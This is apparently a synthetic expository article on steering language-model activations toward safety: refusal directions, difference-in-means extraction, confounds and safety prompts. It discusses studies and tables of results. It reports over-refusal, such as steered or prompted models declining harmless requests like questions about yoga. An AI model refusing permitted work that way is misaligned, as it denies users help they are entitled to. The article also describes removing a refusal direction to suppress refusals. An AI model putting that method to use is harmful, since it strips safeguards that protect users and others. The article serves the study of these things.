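# Searching for a universal safety direction in language model activations with prompts and activation steering

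## What a safety direction is and what would make it universal

A large language model is a program that continues text one piece at a time. Developers train such models to decline dangerous requests and answer honestly, but the training doesn't always work. Whoever runs a model can try to make it safer without retraining it, usually by writing instructions into the prompt. Someone with access to the model's internals can also change the numbers it computes between the prompt and the answer. A safety direction is a direction in the space of those numbers, and shifting them along it is meant to make the model behave more safely. Researchers looking for a universal safety direction want to know whether a single direction can work for every kind of request, language and model, or whether each needs its own.

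### What an added vector does inside a model

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a series of layers. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. In Gemma 2-2B, a small Google model with 26 layers, each activation has 2,304 numbers.

Each layer computes something from the activation and adds the result to it, so the activation is the sum of the token's original numbers and everything the layers have added so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. Part of each layer processes every token separately. The other part, attention, moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes weights that sum to 1 over that token and the ones before it, then copies in information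 from those tokens in proportion to the weights. At the end, the model turns the last token's activation into a probability for every possible next token.

Activation steering exploits the fact that everything in the residual stream gets there by addition. Take a direction $r$, which is a vector of length 1, and a strength $\alpha$, and replace the activation $h$ with

$$h' = h + \alpha r$$

The product $\alpha r$ is the steering vector. Since $r$ has length 1, $h' \cdot r = h \cdot r + \alpha$, so the activation moves by exactly $\alpha$ along $r$ and does not move in any direction perpendicular to it. Elhage and colleagues note that information persists in the residual stream unless a later layer deletes it, so adding the vector at a middle layer can still affect the answer. The later layers are not linear as a whole, so doubling $\alpha$ may not double the effect, and the effect may not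 be a sensible one.

A safety prompt (an instruction to behave safely, placed before the request) changes the same activations through attention, which carries information from the added text to later tokens. The resulting change in those tokens' activations, the prompt shift, can differ from token to token and from request to request, whereas a steering vector is the same wherever someone adds it.

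Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) combine the two approaches in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*. They put an instruction in front of some prompts and leave it off others, measure how much later tokens attend to the instruction, and use those attention weights to decide which tokens and layers to take a direction from. Attention changes how they find this attention-derived direction and where they add it, but they add it in the same way as any other steering vector.

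### Why researchers expect directions at all

The idea that a network represents properties of its input as directions in activation space is called the linear representation hypothesis. It is older than today's models. In 2013, researchers noticed that in the word representations of a small language model, the vector from "king" to "queen" was roughly the same as the vector from "man" to "woman".

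*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) gives some theoretical support for this. It studies a simplified world in which hidden yes-or-no concepts, such as male or female, determine the next word. To predict well, a model has to separate pairs of words that differ in only one concept. If the representations of the contexts stay fixed, this is an ordinary classification problem, and gradient descent (the standard training method) settles on one particular dividing direction. The problem is the same for every pair that differs in the same concept, so the difference vectors between the paired words all end up parallel.

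This is a reason to look for directions, but a fairly weak reason to count on finding one for safety. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) points out that theoretical results of this kind concern only the last layer, while experiments usually find the clearest directions and the most effective steering in the middle layers. Nobody has yet explained the mismatch. The strong form of the hypothesis, that every property is a direction, is also false, because language models represent the days of the week as a circle. The weak form, that some properties are directions, can't be refuted by any experiment, because a property that turns out not to be a direction can always be treated as an exception.

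Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim to name a model, a layer, a property and a set of test data. The choice of property can make a large difference. In a model trained on the board game Othello, a linear probe (a simple classifier that reads activations) could tell black pieces from white ones with only 62 to 75% accuracy. When researchers trained the probe to tell "my" pieces from "your" pieces instead, accuracy rose to 99%, so the model did have a direction, but for a slightly different property. "Safe" may well be like "black", a human category that doesn't match what the model represents.

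### Detecting is not steering

Researchers can use a direction to detect harmful requests, by measuring how far an activation lies along it, or to steer the model, by adding it to the activations to change the model's behaviour. Detection is much easier to achieve, and success at it does not imply that the direction can steer.

The clearest demonstration that a direction can detect a behaviour without controlling it comes from *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2-2B about 50 made-up things, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 real ones. From layer 5 onward, a probe separated the two groups without error. They then tried to make the model admit ignorance by adding the difference in means (the average activation for one group minus the average for the other), but the model refused less and fabricated more. A direction built from the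 words that open a refusal steered better, and its cosine similarity with the difference in means was −0.06, on a scale from 1 for the same direction through 0 for unrelated directions to −1 for opposites. For a different behaviour, wrapping computer-readable output in unwanted formatting marks, a single vector both detected the habit and removed it. The cosine between a detecting and a steering direction did not predict whether the detecting direction would also steer, so researchers still have to add the vector and look at what the model writes.

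Something similar holds for harmful requests. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) extracted one direction at the last token of the user's request and another at the last token of the whole prompt, after the fixed markers that close the user's turn. Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests. To tell the two apart, the researchers appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Adding the first direction made the models switch to "Certainly" for harmless requests, but when the second, the refusal direction, was added, they mostly still answered "No". This suggests that the first direction changes the model's judgement of the request, while the second only makes it decline. In the discussion under their LessWrong post, a reader accepted that the test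 separates the two directions but pointed out that a model that answers "No" has not declined to answer, which perhaps undermines the claim that the second direction governs refusal. The researchers replied that "refusal direction" mainly describes the vector's effect, which may be as shallow as bringing out certain words.

Statistical significance doesn't help much either. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) reports probes for capitulation, the tendency of a model to flip its answer. A direction with a probe score of 0.632 was clearly better than chance, but removing it from the activations changed nothing. Removing one that scored 0.710 also changed nothing, while removing one that scored 0.778 reduced flips by 4.8 percentage points. Three models are too few to set a threshold, but they show that a probe result can be significant even when removing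 the direction has no effect on behaviour.

There is also a mathematical reason to distinguish probes from steering vectors. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) observe in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the two are different objects stored in the same format. If all activations are rewritten in new coordinates, $h \mapsto Ah$, a steering vector $v$ becomes $Av$, but a probe $w$ has to become $A^{-\top}w$ to keep giving the same readings. Anyone who uses probe weights as a steering vector is therefore implicitly assuming that the original coordinates are special.

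### What any claim has to report

Suppose, then, that someone adds a vector and the model does behave differently. Three numbers are needed to say whether it behaves better.

Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that the model answers, with or without a jailbreak, which is a prompt written to get around the model's safety training. Lower is better, but the rate is nearly useless on its own because a model that refuses everything scores zero. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) makes this point before reporting how often models refuse harmless prompts under its own method. That refusal rate also has to be compared with the rate without the intervention. RWKV-6, one of the models tested, refused 32% of the harmless prompts both with and without the intervention, so the intervention had not raised the rate.

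Over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that a model declines, so a model that refuses everything scores 100%. The figure depends heavily on which harmless requests are tested. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) used 1,000 ordinary user queries and 200 queries from XSTest, a set of safe questions that contain alarming words, and found over-refusal consistently worse on XSTest. A vector that causes few refusals on everyday questions can therefore still block many legitimate ones about, say, medicines or crime. The paper also counted partial refusals, which a stricter definition would exclude.

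The third measure is capability, usually a score on tasks unrelated to safety, such as science questions or simple reasoning. It detects a failure that the other two don't, in which the steered model still answers harmless questions but answers them worse.

Refusal rates also depend on the make-up of the test set. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) built theirs so that the unsteered model refused exactly half of the harmful prompts and half of the harmless ones. This makes both increases and decreases in refusal easy to see, but the resulting rates are a poor guide to how often the model would refuse in ordinary use.

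### Four meanings of "universal"

According to Lee and colleagues, each claim about a direction is specific to a model, a layer, a property and some data. Calling a direction universal means that it still works when one of these changes. It matters greatly which one changes, because a direction can still work when the layer changes, for example, but fail when the model does.

"Universal" most commonly means that one direction works for all requests and all kinds of harm. To confirm this, one would extract a direction from some categories of harm, fix the strength, and show that attack success falls on categories not used in the extraction while over-refusal and capability stay roughly the same. A single category refutes the claim if attack success there does not fall, or falls only at a strength where the model starts refusing harmless requests.

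Cosine similarity between refusal directions can't by itself show whether they affect a model differently. Joad and colleagues extracted one direction for each of 11 categories of refusal, from hate speech to questions too vague to answer. Adding any of the 11 had almost the same effect, raising refusals of harmful and harmless requests together, even though the typical cosine similarity between them was 0.4 to 0.6. Taken alone, those similarities would seem to be evidence against the single refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues described in 2024. The shared effect is good evidence for a universal way to make a model refuse, but poor evidence for a universal safety direction, because raising both rates together moves the model toward refusing everything.

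To test whether a safety direction is universal across languages, researchers can extract it in one language and apply it in the others, as Wang and colleagues (2025) did in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*. Transfer can be partial. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) added an English refusal direction to Qwen2.5-14B, and the share of harmful requests the model answered fell from 24% to 1% in Belarusian and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. The drop was larger in Tajik, yet the model still answered far more harmful requests in Tajik than in Belarusian. A claim of universality across languages should therefore report the final rate for each language, and a language whose rate stays far above the rest counts against the claim.

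"All models" is the hardest of the four to define, because the individual numbers in a direction have no meaning outside the model they came from. Elhage and colleagues show that one could rotate the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that touches it, without changing the model's behaviour. Universality across models could still mean one of two things. The weaker claim is that the same method yields a working direction in every model, and one model where the method fails is enough to refute it. The stronger claim is that a direction found in one model works in another after a translation between their activation spaces. *Do Models Share Safety Representations?* (2026) sets up a test of the stronger claim for image generation and requires that the translation use no unsafe data from the target model. Without this restriction, one could use unsafe examples from the target to find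 a new direction there, and success would not show that the two models share anything.

The last meaning reaches past refusal to other safety properties, such as honesty, bias or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Here a direction would have to improve several properties at once, and making one better at the expense of another would refute the claim. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *STEERINGSAFETY*, steer one property at a time and measure what happens to the rest. They sum up the side effects as entanglement, the root mean square of the changes in all the scores that they were not trying to move:

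$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{d \in P}\left(y_d^{\text{steered}} - y_d\right)^2}$$

Here $P$ is the collection of tests for the other properties and $y_d$ is the score on test $d$. Squaring treats improvements and deteriorations alike. That is reasonable if the aim is a vector that changes no other property, but a direction that made a model safer in every respect would score badly, so finding such a direction requires the signed change on each test. The signed changes that Siu and colleagues report are discouraging. Steering against one kind of hallucination, answers that contradict the text the model was given, moved Gemma 2-2B's political answers to the left and Llama 3.1 8B's to the right. In one setting meant to limit side effects, it also made the Llama model more biased and more likely to answer harmful requests.

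## Extracting a direction from contrasting prompts

Most candidate safety directions come from the same procedure. A researcher collects two sets of prompts that should differ in only one property, runs the model on both, and records the activations at some layer and token. Subtracting one set's average activation from the other's gives a vector. Each combination of layer and token gives a different vector, so the researcher tests these vectors on held-out prompts and keeps one.

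Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran this procedure on 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. In each model they found one direction that controls refusal, which is where the idea of a single refusal direction comes from. Removing the direction suppressed refusal, and adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for instance, declined to list the physical benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

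### From two sets of prompts to a vector

Arditi and colleagues drew 128 harmful requests from three public collections (AdvBench, MaliciousInstruct and TDC2023) and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a dataset of everyday instructions. This small sample seems to be roughly enough. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compares vectors from small samples with a vector from 500 pairs of prompts. For most datasets, the cosine similarity passed 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150. These similarities are slightly inflated because the small samples were drawn from the same 500 pairs. Joad and colleagues used only 32 prompts per set, so sampling noise may account for some of the distance between their 11 refusal directions, although they checked stability on independent samples where they had enough data. If the two sets of prompts are poorly contrasted, adding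 more prompts only gives a steadier estimate of the wrong direction.

The researcher must also choose where to read the activations. A chat model receives each request inside a template, whose fixed markers show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. Arditi and colleagues read the activations at the markers that follow the request. By then, attention has carried the content of the request forward, and the model is about to produce the first word of its answer. These markers are also identical in every prompt, so a difference between the two averages can't come from the markers themselves.

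Write $h(x)$ for the activation that prompt $x$ produces at the chosen layer and token, and $D_+$ and $D_-$ for the two contrast sets. The difference in means is

$$v = \frac{1}{|D_+|}\sum_{x \in D_+} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_-|}\sum_{x \in D_-} h(x)$$

and dividing $v$ by its length gives the unit direction $r$.

Suppose activations had only two numbers, with a harmful mean of $(3, 1)$ and a harmless mean of $(1, 2)$. Then $v = (2, -1)$. Its length is $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.236$, so $r \approx (0.894, -0.447)$. Projecting the two means onto $r$ gives

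$$(3,1)\cdot r \approx 2.236, \qquad (1,2)\cdot r = 0$$

The zero is a coincidence of these numbers, and only the gap of 2.236 matters. Adding $v$ to the harmless mean gives exactly the harmful mean. It also lowers the second number by 1, even if that number is unrelated to harm.

Sometimes a behaviour has no natural opposite to collect. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes a common workaround, which is to subtract the average of the whole dataset, including the examples that show the behaviour. This sounds like a different contrast, but it gives the same direction. If a share $p$ of the dataset shows the behaviour, then

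$$\mu_+ - \mu_{\text{all}} = (1-p)(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$$

so the vector only gets shorter.

Principal components and linear classifiers can give a different direction because they account for how the activations spread around their averages. A principal component is the direction along which activations vary most. Its sign is arbitrary, so researchers use the difference in means to choose which way it points. A linear classifier uses the boundary that best separates the two sets, and so gives less weight to numbers that vary a lot within each set. If both sets are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the best linear boundary has weights proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}v$.

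In the two-number example, suppose the first number has a variance of 1 within each set, the second has a variance of 4, and the two are uncorrelated. The classifier's direction is then about $(0.992, -0.124)$, which gives little weight to the noisy second number. The first principal component of the two sets pooled together is about $(0.208, -0.978)$, which gives most of its weight to that noisy number. The cosine similarity with the difference in means is 0.94 for the classifier's direction and 0.62 for the principal component.

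None of these methods is always best for steering. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, compared several of them on AxBench, a benchmark of how well steering gets a model to include a given concept in its answers. On Qwen3-8B, principal components of the target set alone scored 0.49 out of 2 and the difference in means scored 0.41. When they steered Gemma 2 9B towards personality traits, the difference in means scored higher, at 77.2 out of 100 against 72.7. Davarmanesh and colleagues instead fit their attention-derived direction with Recursive Feature Machines, which learn which features matter for a prediction.

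### Choosing among the candidates

Five marker tokens and 32 layers give 160 candidates, and generating full answers with each of them would take a long time. Arditi and colleagues instead estimate the chance of refusal from the first token of the answer. Each model tends to open its refusals in the same few ways, such as "I cannot", so they add up the probabilities of those first tokens and convert the sum to log-odds, where 0 means an even chance of refusal. They keep a candidate only if adding it on harmless validation prompts raises the average log-odds above 0. It must also change little else about the model's behaviour on harmless prompts, and it has to come from the first 80% of the layers, because a vector from the last layers might directly produce the words of a refusal. From the remaining candidates, they choose the one that most strongly controls refusal of harmful requests.

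The chosen vector came from layer 12 of 32 in Llama 3 8B, layer 21 of 80 in Llama 2 70B and layer 62 of 80 in Qwen 72B, so a layer that works in one model is a poor guess for another. The strength of the effect also varied. On the harmless validation prompts, the vector brought the average log-odds of refusal to 6.85 in Gemma 7B, which corresponds to near-certain refusal, but only to 0.13 in Llama 3 70B, which corresponds to a refusal probability of about 53%.

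Under the first of these conditions, a candidate direction passes if it makes the model refuse harmless requests. Although this is a sensible way to show that a direction controls refusal, using it to choose a direction for deployment is a bad idea because it selects for over-refusal. A search for a safety direction would do better to score candidates on whether they make the model refuse harmful requests it currently answers, and to reject those that also make it refuse more harmless ones.

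The shortcut can also misread an answer. "I can do that!" starts with the same word as "I cannot", and some refusals start with neither. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *COSMIC*, therefore select a direction without reading any output. They begin with the 10% of layers where the activations for harmful and harmless prompts have the lowest cosine similarity, on the assumption that these layers represent refusal most strongly. They then add each candidate to harmless prompts and measure how closely the resulting activations in those layers resemble those of ordinary harmful prompts:

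$$S_{\text{refuse}} = \cos(\bar{a}_+, \bar{b})$$

Here $\bar{a}_+$ is the average activation for harmless prompts with the candidate added, and $\bar{b}$ is the average for harmful prompts without it. A second term makes the opposite comparison, and the method selects the candidate with the highest sum. Like the earlier method, it excludes late layers and candidates that disturb harmless prompts too much. In tests on Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, these directions generally steered about as well as directions chosen from outputs, though sometimes worse.

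COSMIC is most useful when counting refusals can't tell a good candidate from a bad one. Siu and colleagues created this situation by giving six models a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) that made them refuse everything. When the system prompt affected only the selection step, adding the chosen vector still made Llama 3.1 8B refuse all the harmless test requests. Llama 3.1 70B refused 46%, which was 24 percentage points lower than usual. When the system prompt also affected the prompts used to compute the vectors, Llama 3.1 8B still refused 95%, but Qwen2.5-72B fell from 63% to 1%. The two contrast sets still differed in harm, but the models now refused both, so Qwen's usual direction probably depended on the difference in refusal.

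They also tried COSMIC on five models with weakened refusal. At the standard strength, the vector lowered attack success by 10 to 20% with little effect on harmless requests. Doubling or tripling the strength gave erratic results, and made attacks on Gemma 2 9B succeed more often than with no steering.

The score has a weakness. A vector scores higher when it makes the model's activations on harmless prompts more like those on harmful prompts. If the two sets also differ in topic or wording, reproducing that difference also raises the score. No method of selecting vectors on held-out prompts from the same collections can correct this, because the held-out prompts differ in the same way.

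### What the contrast picks out

A model usually refuses harmful requests, so a contrast between harmful and harmless requests captures both harmfulness and refusal. Arditi and colleagues strengthened the link between the two in their validation and test data by removing harmful requests that the model was likely to answer and harmless ones it was likely to refuse. They acknowledge that their "refusal direction" could represent "harm" or "danger" instead. The model's remark about the dangers of yoga is consistent with either interpretation.

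Separating the two properties requires requests that the model handles wrongly. Zhao and colleagues collected harmful requests that models answered and harmless requests that they refused. They then checked whether the activations for each request were closer to those for refused harmful requests or to those for answered harmless ones. Activations at the last token of the request grouped by harm, so a harmful request lay with the other harmful ones even if the model answered it. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the template's closing markers, the same request lay with the answered ones. Of the neighbouring positions they examined, only the last token of the request showed the grouping by harm.

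In Llama 2, the two resulting directions had a cosine similarity of only around 0.1. The difference in contrast may not explain this low similarity, because the token position also changed, and that alone could lower it.

Better evidence comes from asking the model whether a request could cause harm. For harmless requests, mainly the harmfulness direction, rather than the refusal direction, changed the correct answer of "No". Zhao and colleagues also tested harmful requests, for which the correct answer is "Certainly". Moving the activations backwards along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No", and so did adding the refusal direction. The refusal direction thus led to "No" whether or not that was correct, as expected if it mainly makes the model produce words of refusal.

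The harmfulness direction can also help detect harmful prompts. On Qwen2, a detector that Zhao and colleagues built from these activations caught 75% of harmful prompts disguised by persuasion, while Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to flag unsafe content, caught 17.8%.

Later work mostly supports the separation between the harm and refusal directions. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) extracts a harm direction from matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests and reports a cosine similarity of 0.16 between it and the refusal direction in GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI. *HARC* (2026) starts from this separation and trains models to couple the two directions, so that recognising harm leads more reliably to refusal.

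The most serious doubt is about the token at which researchers measure harm. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), the last token of the request explained how far prompts lay along the harm direction in 71 of 75 training runs. The template's markers are the same in every prompt, but the last token of a request may be a full stop, a question mark or an ordinary word. If harmful requests tend to end differently from harmless ones, a difference in means at that position partly measures punctuation. This could produce some of the grouping that Zhao and colleagues saw, but it is much harder to see how a vector for punctuation could make a model say that a harmless request is dangerous. The simple precaution is to end every prompt in both sets with the same token.

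Researchers can also directly contrast requests that a model refuses with requests that it answers. In *Minionese* (2026), Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra compute a refusal direction this way. Separately, they compute a harmfulness subspace (a small group of directions) from the weights of classifiers trained on harmful and harmless prompts. They read both at the same token, after the request, which removes one of the differences in the comparison by Zhao and colleagues. But a contrast based on the model's own behaviour reflects the model's mistakes. If a model often refuses questions about medicines, the refused set will contain many of them, and the direction will partly represent medicine.

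A third contrast uses the same requests with and without a safety instruction in front. The average difference in activations is the average prompt shift. Each request is its own control, so topic cancels out. The effect of having any extra text in the prompt remains, and a researcher needs a second comparison, with a neutral instruction of the same length, to subtract it. Arditi and colleagues cite work by Zheng and colleagues (2024), who found that safety prompts move activations in a direction distinct from the one that separates harmful from harmless requests.

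The selection rule can also change the meaning of a direction. In *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models*, Li, Damianou and colleagues (2025) computed candidates for a music assistant's "safety direction" from pairs of safe and unsafe playlist requests. They then chose the layer and token with rules that Arditi and colleagues had designed for refusal, so they selected the candidate that best controlled refusal.

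### Topic, wording and length

A confound is any property, other than the intended one, that differs between the contrast sets. In the two-number example, let the first number represent harm and the second topic. If both sets had the same mix of topics, the extracted direction would have been $(2, 0)$. The direction actually extracted has a high cosine similarity with $(2, 0)$, 0.894, but each unit of steering along it also moves the activation 0.447 along the topic axis.

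Xenos and colleagues measured how much a topic confound can weaken a steering vector. For each of ten AxBench concepts, they built one training set with a natural mix of topics and another of equal size in which about 90% of the examples came from a single topic cluster. They computed each vector by subtracting the average activation over all the concepts from the average for the target concept. The vector from the skewed set had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the topic direction and a steering score of 0.306, compared with 0.565 for the natural mix. Removing the topic component raised the score to 0.583, so the skewed vector still contained the useful signal.

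Their own method does nearly as well without topic labels. It finds directions along which the target examples vary more than examples of other concepts do, and keeps only the part of the vector that lies along them. With the skewed data, it scored 0.543, and the resulting vector had a cosine of 0.071 with the topic direction. None of their four test domains involves refusal, so these results don't show whether the method works for a safety direction.

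A topic confound shows up in generated text as stray subject matter. In *Steering Without Breaking* (2026), an attempt to make a model write more formal film reviews led it to repeat "president of the Senate" in loops. The features used for steering had captured the vocabulary of a particular domain along with formality. Learning them from film reviews instead kept the domain the same on both sides of the contrast. Similarly, a model steered with a confounded safety direction might bring up weapons or hacking when asked about cooking.

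Differences in wording are harder to spot, because a classifier that relies on them can still do very well on the original data. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained linear classifiers on activations to separate malicious prompts from benign ones. Their datasets included AdvBench and Alpaca, which Arditi and colleagues also used. They then rewrote the malicious prompts to be harmless while keeping the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. With Llama 3.1 8B, the classifier had recognised 99.5% of the AdvBench prompts as malicious, but it recognised only 20.6% of the rewritten ones as harmless. That figure rose to 96% when they paraphrased the rewritten prompts, so much of what the classifier had learned was how AdvBench phrases requests.

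The classifiers also reacted to individual words. They wrongly flagged harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process, 40 to 80% of the time. Wang and colleagues also trained a simple text classifier that only counts words and short phrases, with no access to the model, and its accuracy on the original data was usually above 95%. Training such a classifier is a quick first check for any pair of contrast sets, because if word counts alone can separate them, separating them with activations proves very little.

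These results don't overturn Arditi and colleagues' finding. Their direction changes whether models refuse, which would be unexpected if it represented only phrasing. But part of the vector may still represent phrasing, and steering adds that part too.

The usual remedy is to write each harmless prompt as a close copy of a harmful one. Ifebi and colleagues did this for 385 AdvBench requests, replacing only the harmful phrases and having people check that structure and length stayed the same. This controls for phrasing, but vocabulary is still confounded with harmfulness because the alarming words appear only in the harmful prompts. Adding harmless prompts that contain such words would help.

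Filtering can also separate matched pairs. Li and colleagues started with matched pairs, then dropped every prompt on which the model's response disagreed with the label. For hate, this left 256 unsafe prompts and 462 safe ones, so at least 206 of the safe prompts had lost their partner. When a shared template might be causing a similarity, a control pair built from the same template helps. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) used such a control. The control prompts resembled each other more than the refused ones did at every layer, so the template could not explain any extra similarity between refusals.

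Differences in length often accompany other differences between prompts. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts "Draft a professional email summarizing quarterly performance" with "Text a friend about how the quarter went" to get a formality direction. The two prompts also call for answers of different lengths, in different media and for different readers. If the direction partly represents length, longer prompts should have higher projections onto it even within one contrast set, and adding it may lengthen or shorten the model's answers. Plotting the projections against token count is enough to reveal the first effect. The same paper evaluates its vectors on 50 held-out prompts, some of which change the topic or genre. Such prompts can expose a confound that a random split of the original data would miss.

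## Steering with a safety prompt

A safety prompt also shifts a model's activations. The idea of studying it as a form of steering goes back to *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models* (Zheng, Yin and colleagues, 2024), which examined why a few sentences in front of a harmful request make a model decline it. One hypothesis was that models are bad at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, and the prompt helps them do it. The other was that models already recognise harmful requests but answer anyway, and the prompt makes them more likely to refuse.

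A safety prompt that helps the model recognize harmful requests should move the activations for harmful and harmless requests further apart, while one that only encourages refusal should move both in the same direction, so the model would also refuse more harmless requests.

### What three safety prompts did to eight models

Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write pairs of harmful and harmless "How to" questions that share a verb, such as how to dispose of evidence after a crime and how to dispose of recyclable materials. They dropped pairs if GPT-3.5 refused the harmless question, checked the rest by hand, and chose questions of similar length. This left 100 harmful questions averaging 14.0 tokens and 100 harmless ones averaging 13.8. Sentence format and length therefore can't explain much of any difference between the two sets.

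They put these questions to eight chat models with 7 billion parameters each, with no safety prompt and with each of three. The "default" prompt was the official one for Llama 2, the "short" prompt was its first two sentences, and the third was Mistral's official prompt, slightly modified. For every combination they sampled 20 answers per question. A safety classifier, LlamaGuard, judged the answers to harmful questions, and a search for phrases such as "I cannot" picked out refusals of harmless ones. For five of the models, each cell below gives the percentage of harmful questions answered, then the percentage of harmless questions refused:

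| Model | No prompt | Short | Mistral | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| orca-2 | 54 / 0 | 3 / 9 | 2 / 6 | 2 / 4 |
| openchat-3.5 | 67 / 0 | 29 / 1 | 21 / 1 | 12 / 2 |
| mistral-instruct-v0.1 | 65 / 0 | 55 / 2 | 31 / 0 | 20 / 5 |
| codellama-instruct | 4 / 6 | 0 / 21 | 1 / 15 | 1 / 20 |
| llama-2-chat | 0 / 4 | 0 / 10 | 0 / 11 | 0 / 21 |

The default prompt cut the share of harmful questions that orca-2 answered from 54% to 2%. Llama-2-chat had heavy safety training and already refused every harmful question, so the prompt only made it worse on this test, raising its refusal rate on harmless questions from 4% to 21%.

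These percentages count a question if even one of its 20 answers went wrong, which makes the changes look larger. As a share of individual answers, orca-2's errors fell from 16.5% to 0.1%. The default prompt roughly doubled llama-2-chat's rate of refusing harmless questions by this measure, from 2.7% to 5.6%, compared with a fivefold increase when counted by question.

The wording of the safety prompt mattered much more for some models than for others. All three prompts worked about equally well on orca-2, but mistral-instruct-v0.1 answered 55% of harmful questions with the short prompt and 20% with the full text it came from.

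### Where the requests moved

To see what the prompts changed internally, Zheng and colleagues took the activation of the last input token at the final layer. For each model, they pooled eight groups of activations (harmful and harmless questions, without a prompt and with each of the three prompts) and plotted them along the first two principal components. They fitted one boundary between harmful and harmless questions and another between refused and answered ones, using logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs a probability.

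Harmful and harmless questions were already largely separate without a safety prompt, and adding one did not noticeably widen the gap. But the three prompts moved the questions in similar directions, usually partly towards higher refusal. This shift was clearest for harmful questions, though harmless ones also moved that way. Zheng and colleagues rejected the first hypothesis and accepted the second.

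The similarity between prompts is less impressive than it sounds, because one of the three is an excerpt from another and the Mistral prompt asks for much the same things in different words. The prompts weren't compared with neutral text of similar length, so part of the common shift may come from having any instruction at all. The plots show only two components, which account for 55% of the variance in llama-2-chat but only 23% in codellama-instruct. Since these components come from the pooled data, they favour whatever the prompts have in common, and a part of the shift peculiar to one prompt could easily lie outside the plot.

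The refusal boundary is also somewhat circular. The data used to fit it included the prompted questions, which the models refused more often, so the prompts' own effect helped define "towards refusal". The rise in actual refusals is the firmer result because it doesn't depend on the plots.

The first hypothesis also had little chance of being confirmed on these questions. If a model can already separate two sets of questions, a prompt can't improve the separation much, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their questions were unambiguous while real ones often aren't. They also looked only at the last token of the whole prompt. Zhao and colleagues found the grouping by harm at the last token of the request, and a safety prompt could improve the model's recognition of harm there without this showing in Zheng and colleagues' plots.

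### Better recognition or more refusal?

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate how well someone can tell two things apart from how readily they say "yes", offers a way to test the hypotheses on behaviour alone. Let $H$ be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and $F$ the share of harmless requests that it refuses. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

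where $z$ converts a share into the corresponding number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A higher $d'$ means that refusals separate harmful from harmless requests better. A lower $c$ means that the model refuses more readily, whatever the request. The first hypothesis predicts that a safety prompt raises $d'$, and the second that it lowers $c$.

In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) applied these measures to 13 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. They wrote 72 system prompts with eight aims, such as refusing unsafe requests, answering directly or asking for clarification, at three levels of detail. The prompt's aim explained 29% of the variation in $c$ that the other factors did not, but only 8% for $d'$. Average $c$ was 0.30 with prompts about refusing and 0.55 with prompts about answering, and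 it was lower with the refusing prompts in all 13 models. More detailed instructions also made models more likely to refuse, lowering $c$ from 0.51 to 0.36, while $d'$ stayed around 2.4. The choice of model affected $d'$ far more than anything in the prompts did.

This supports the second hypothesis on much newer models and a much wider range of wordings, though it provides no evidence about activations. The evidence for the three proprietary models is limited, since each was tested on only 28 to 30 requests. Asking for clarification counted as not refusing, even when the request was harmful. $d'$ measures only the distinctions that appear in the model's refusals, and the model may recognise others.

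Gupta and Tanwisuth's main analysis also compared prompts only with one another, leaving out the condition with no system prompt. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2026), in *The Safety Operator*, report the missing comparison for Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model. They measured attack success and over-refusal on 100 pairs of harmful and harmless requests, and $d'$ and $c$ follow from those rates:

| Prompt | Attack success | Over-refusal | $d'$ | $c$ |
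|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.5% | 11.6% | 1.82 | 0.28 |
| One-sentence safety prompt | 13.8% | 19.6% | 1.95 | −0.12 |
| The same, with a hand-written addition | 10.1% | 25.6% | 1.94 | −0.31 |

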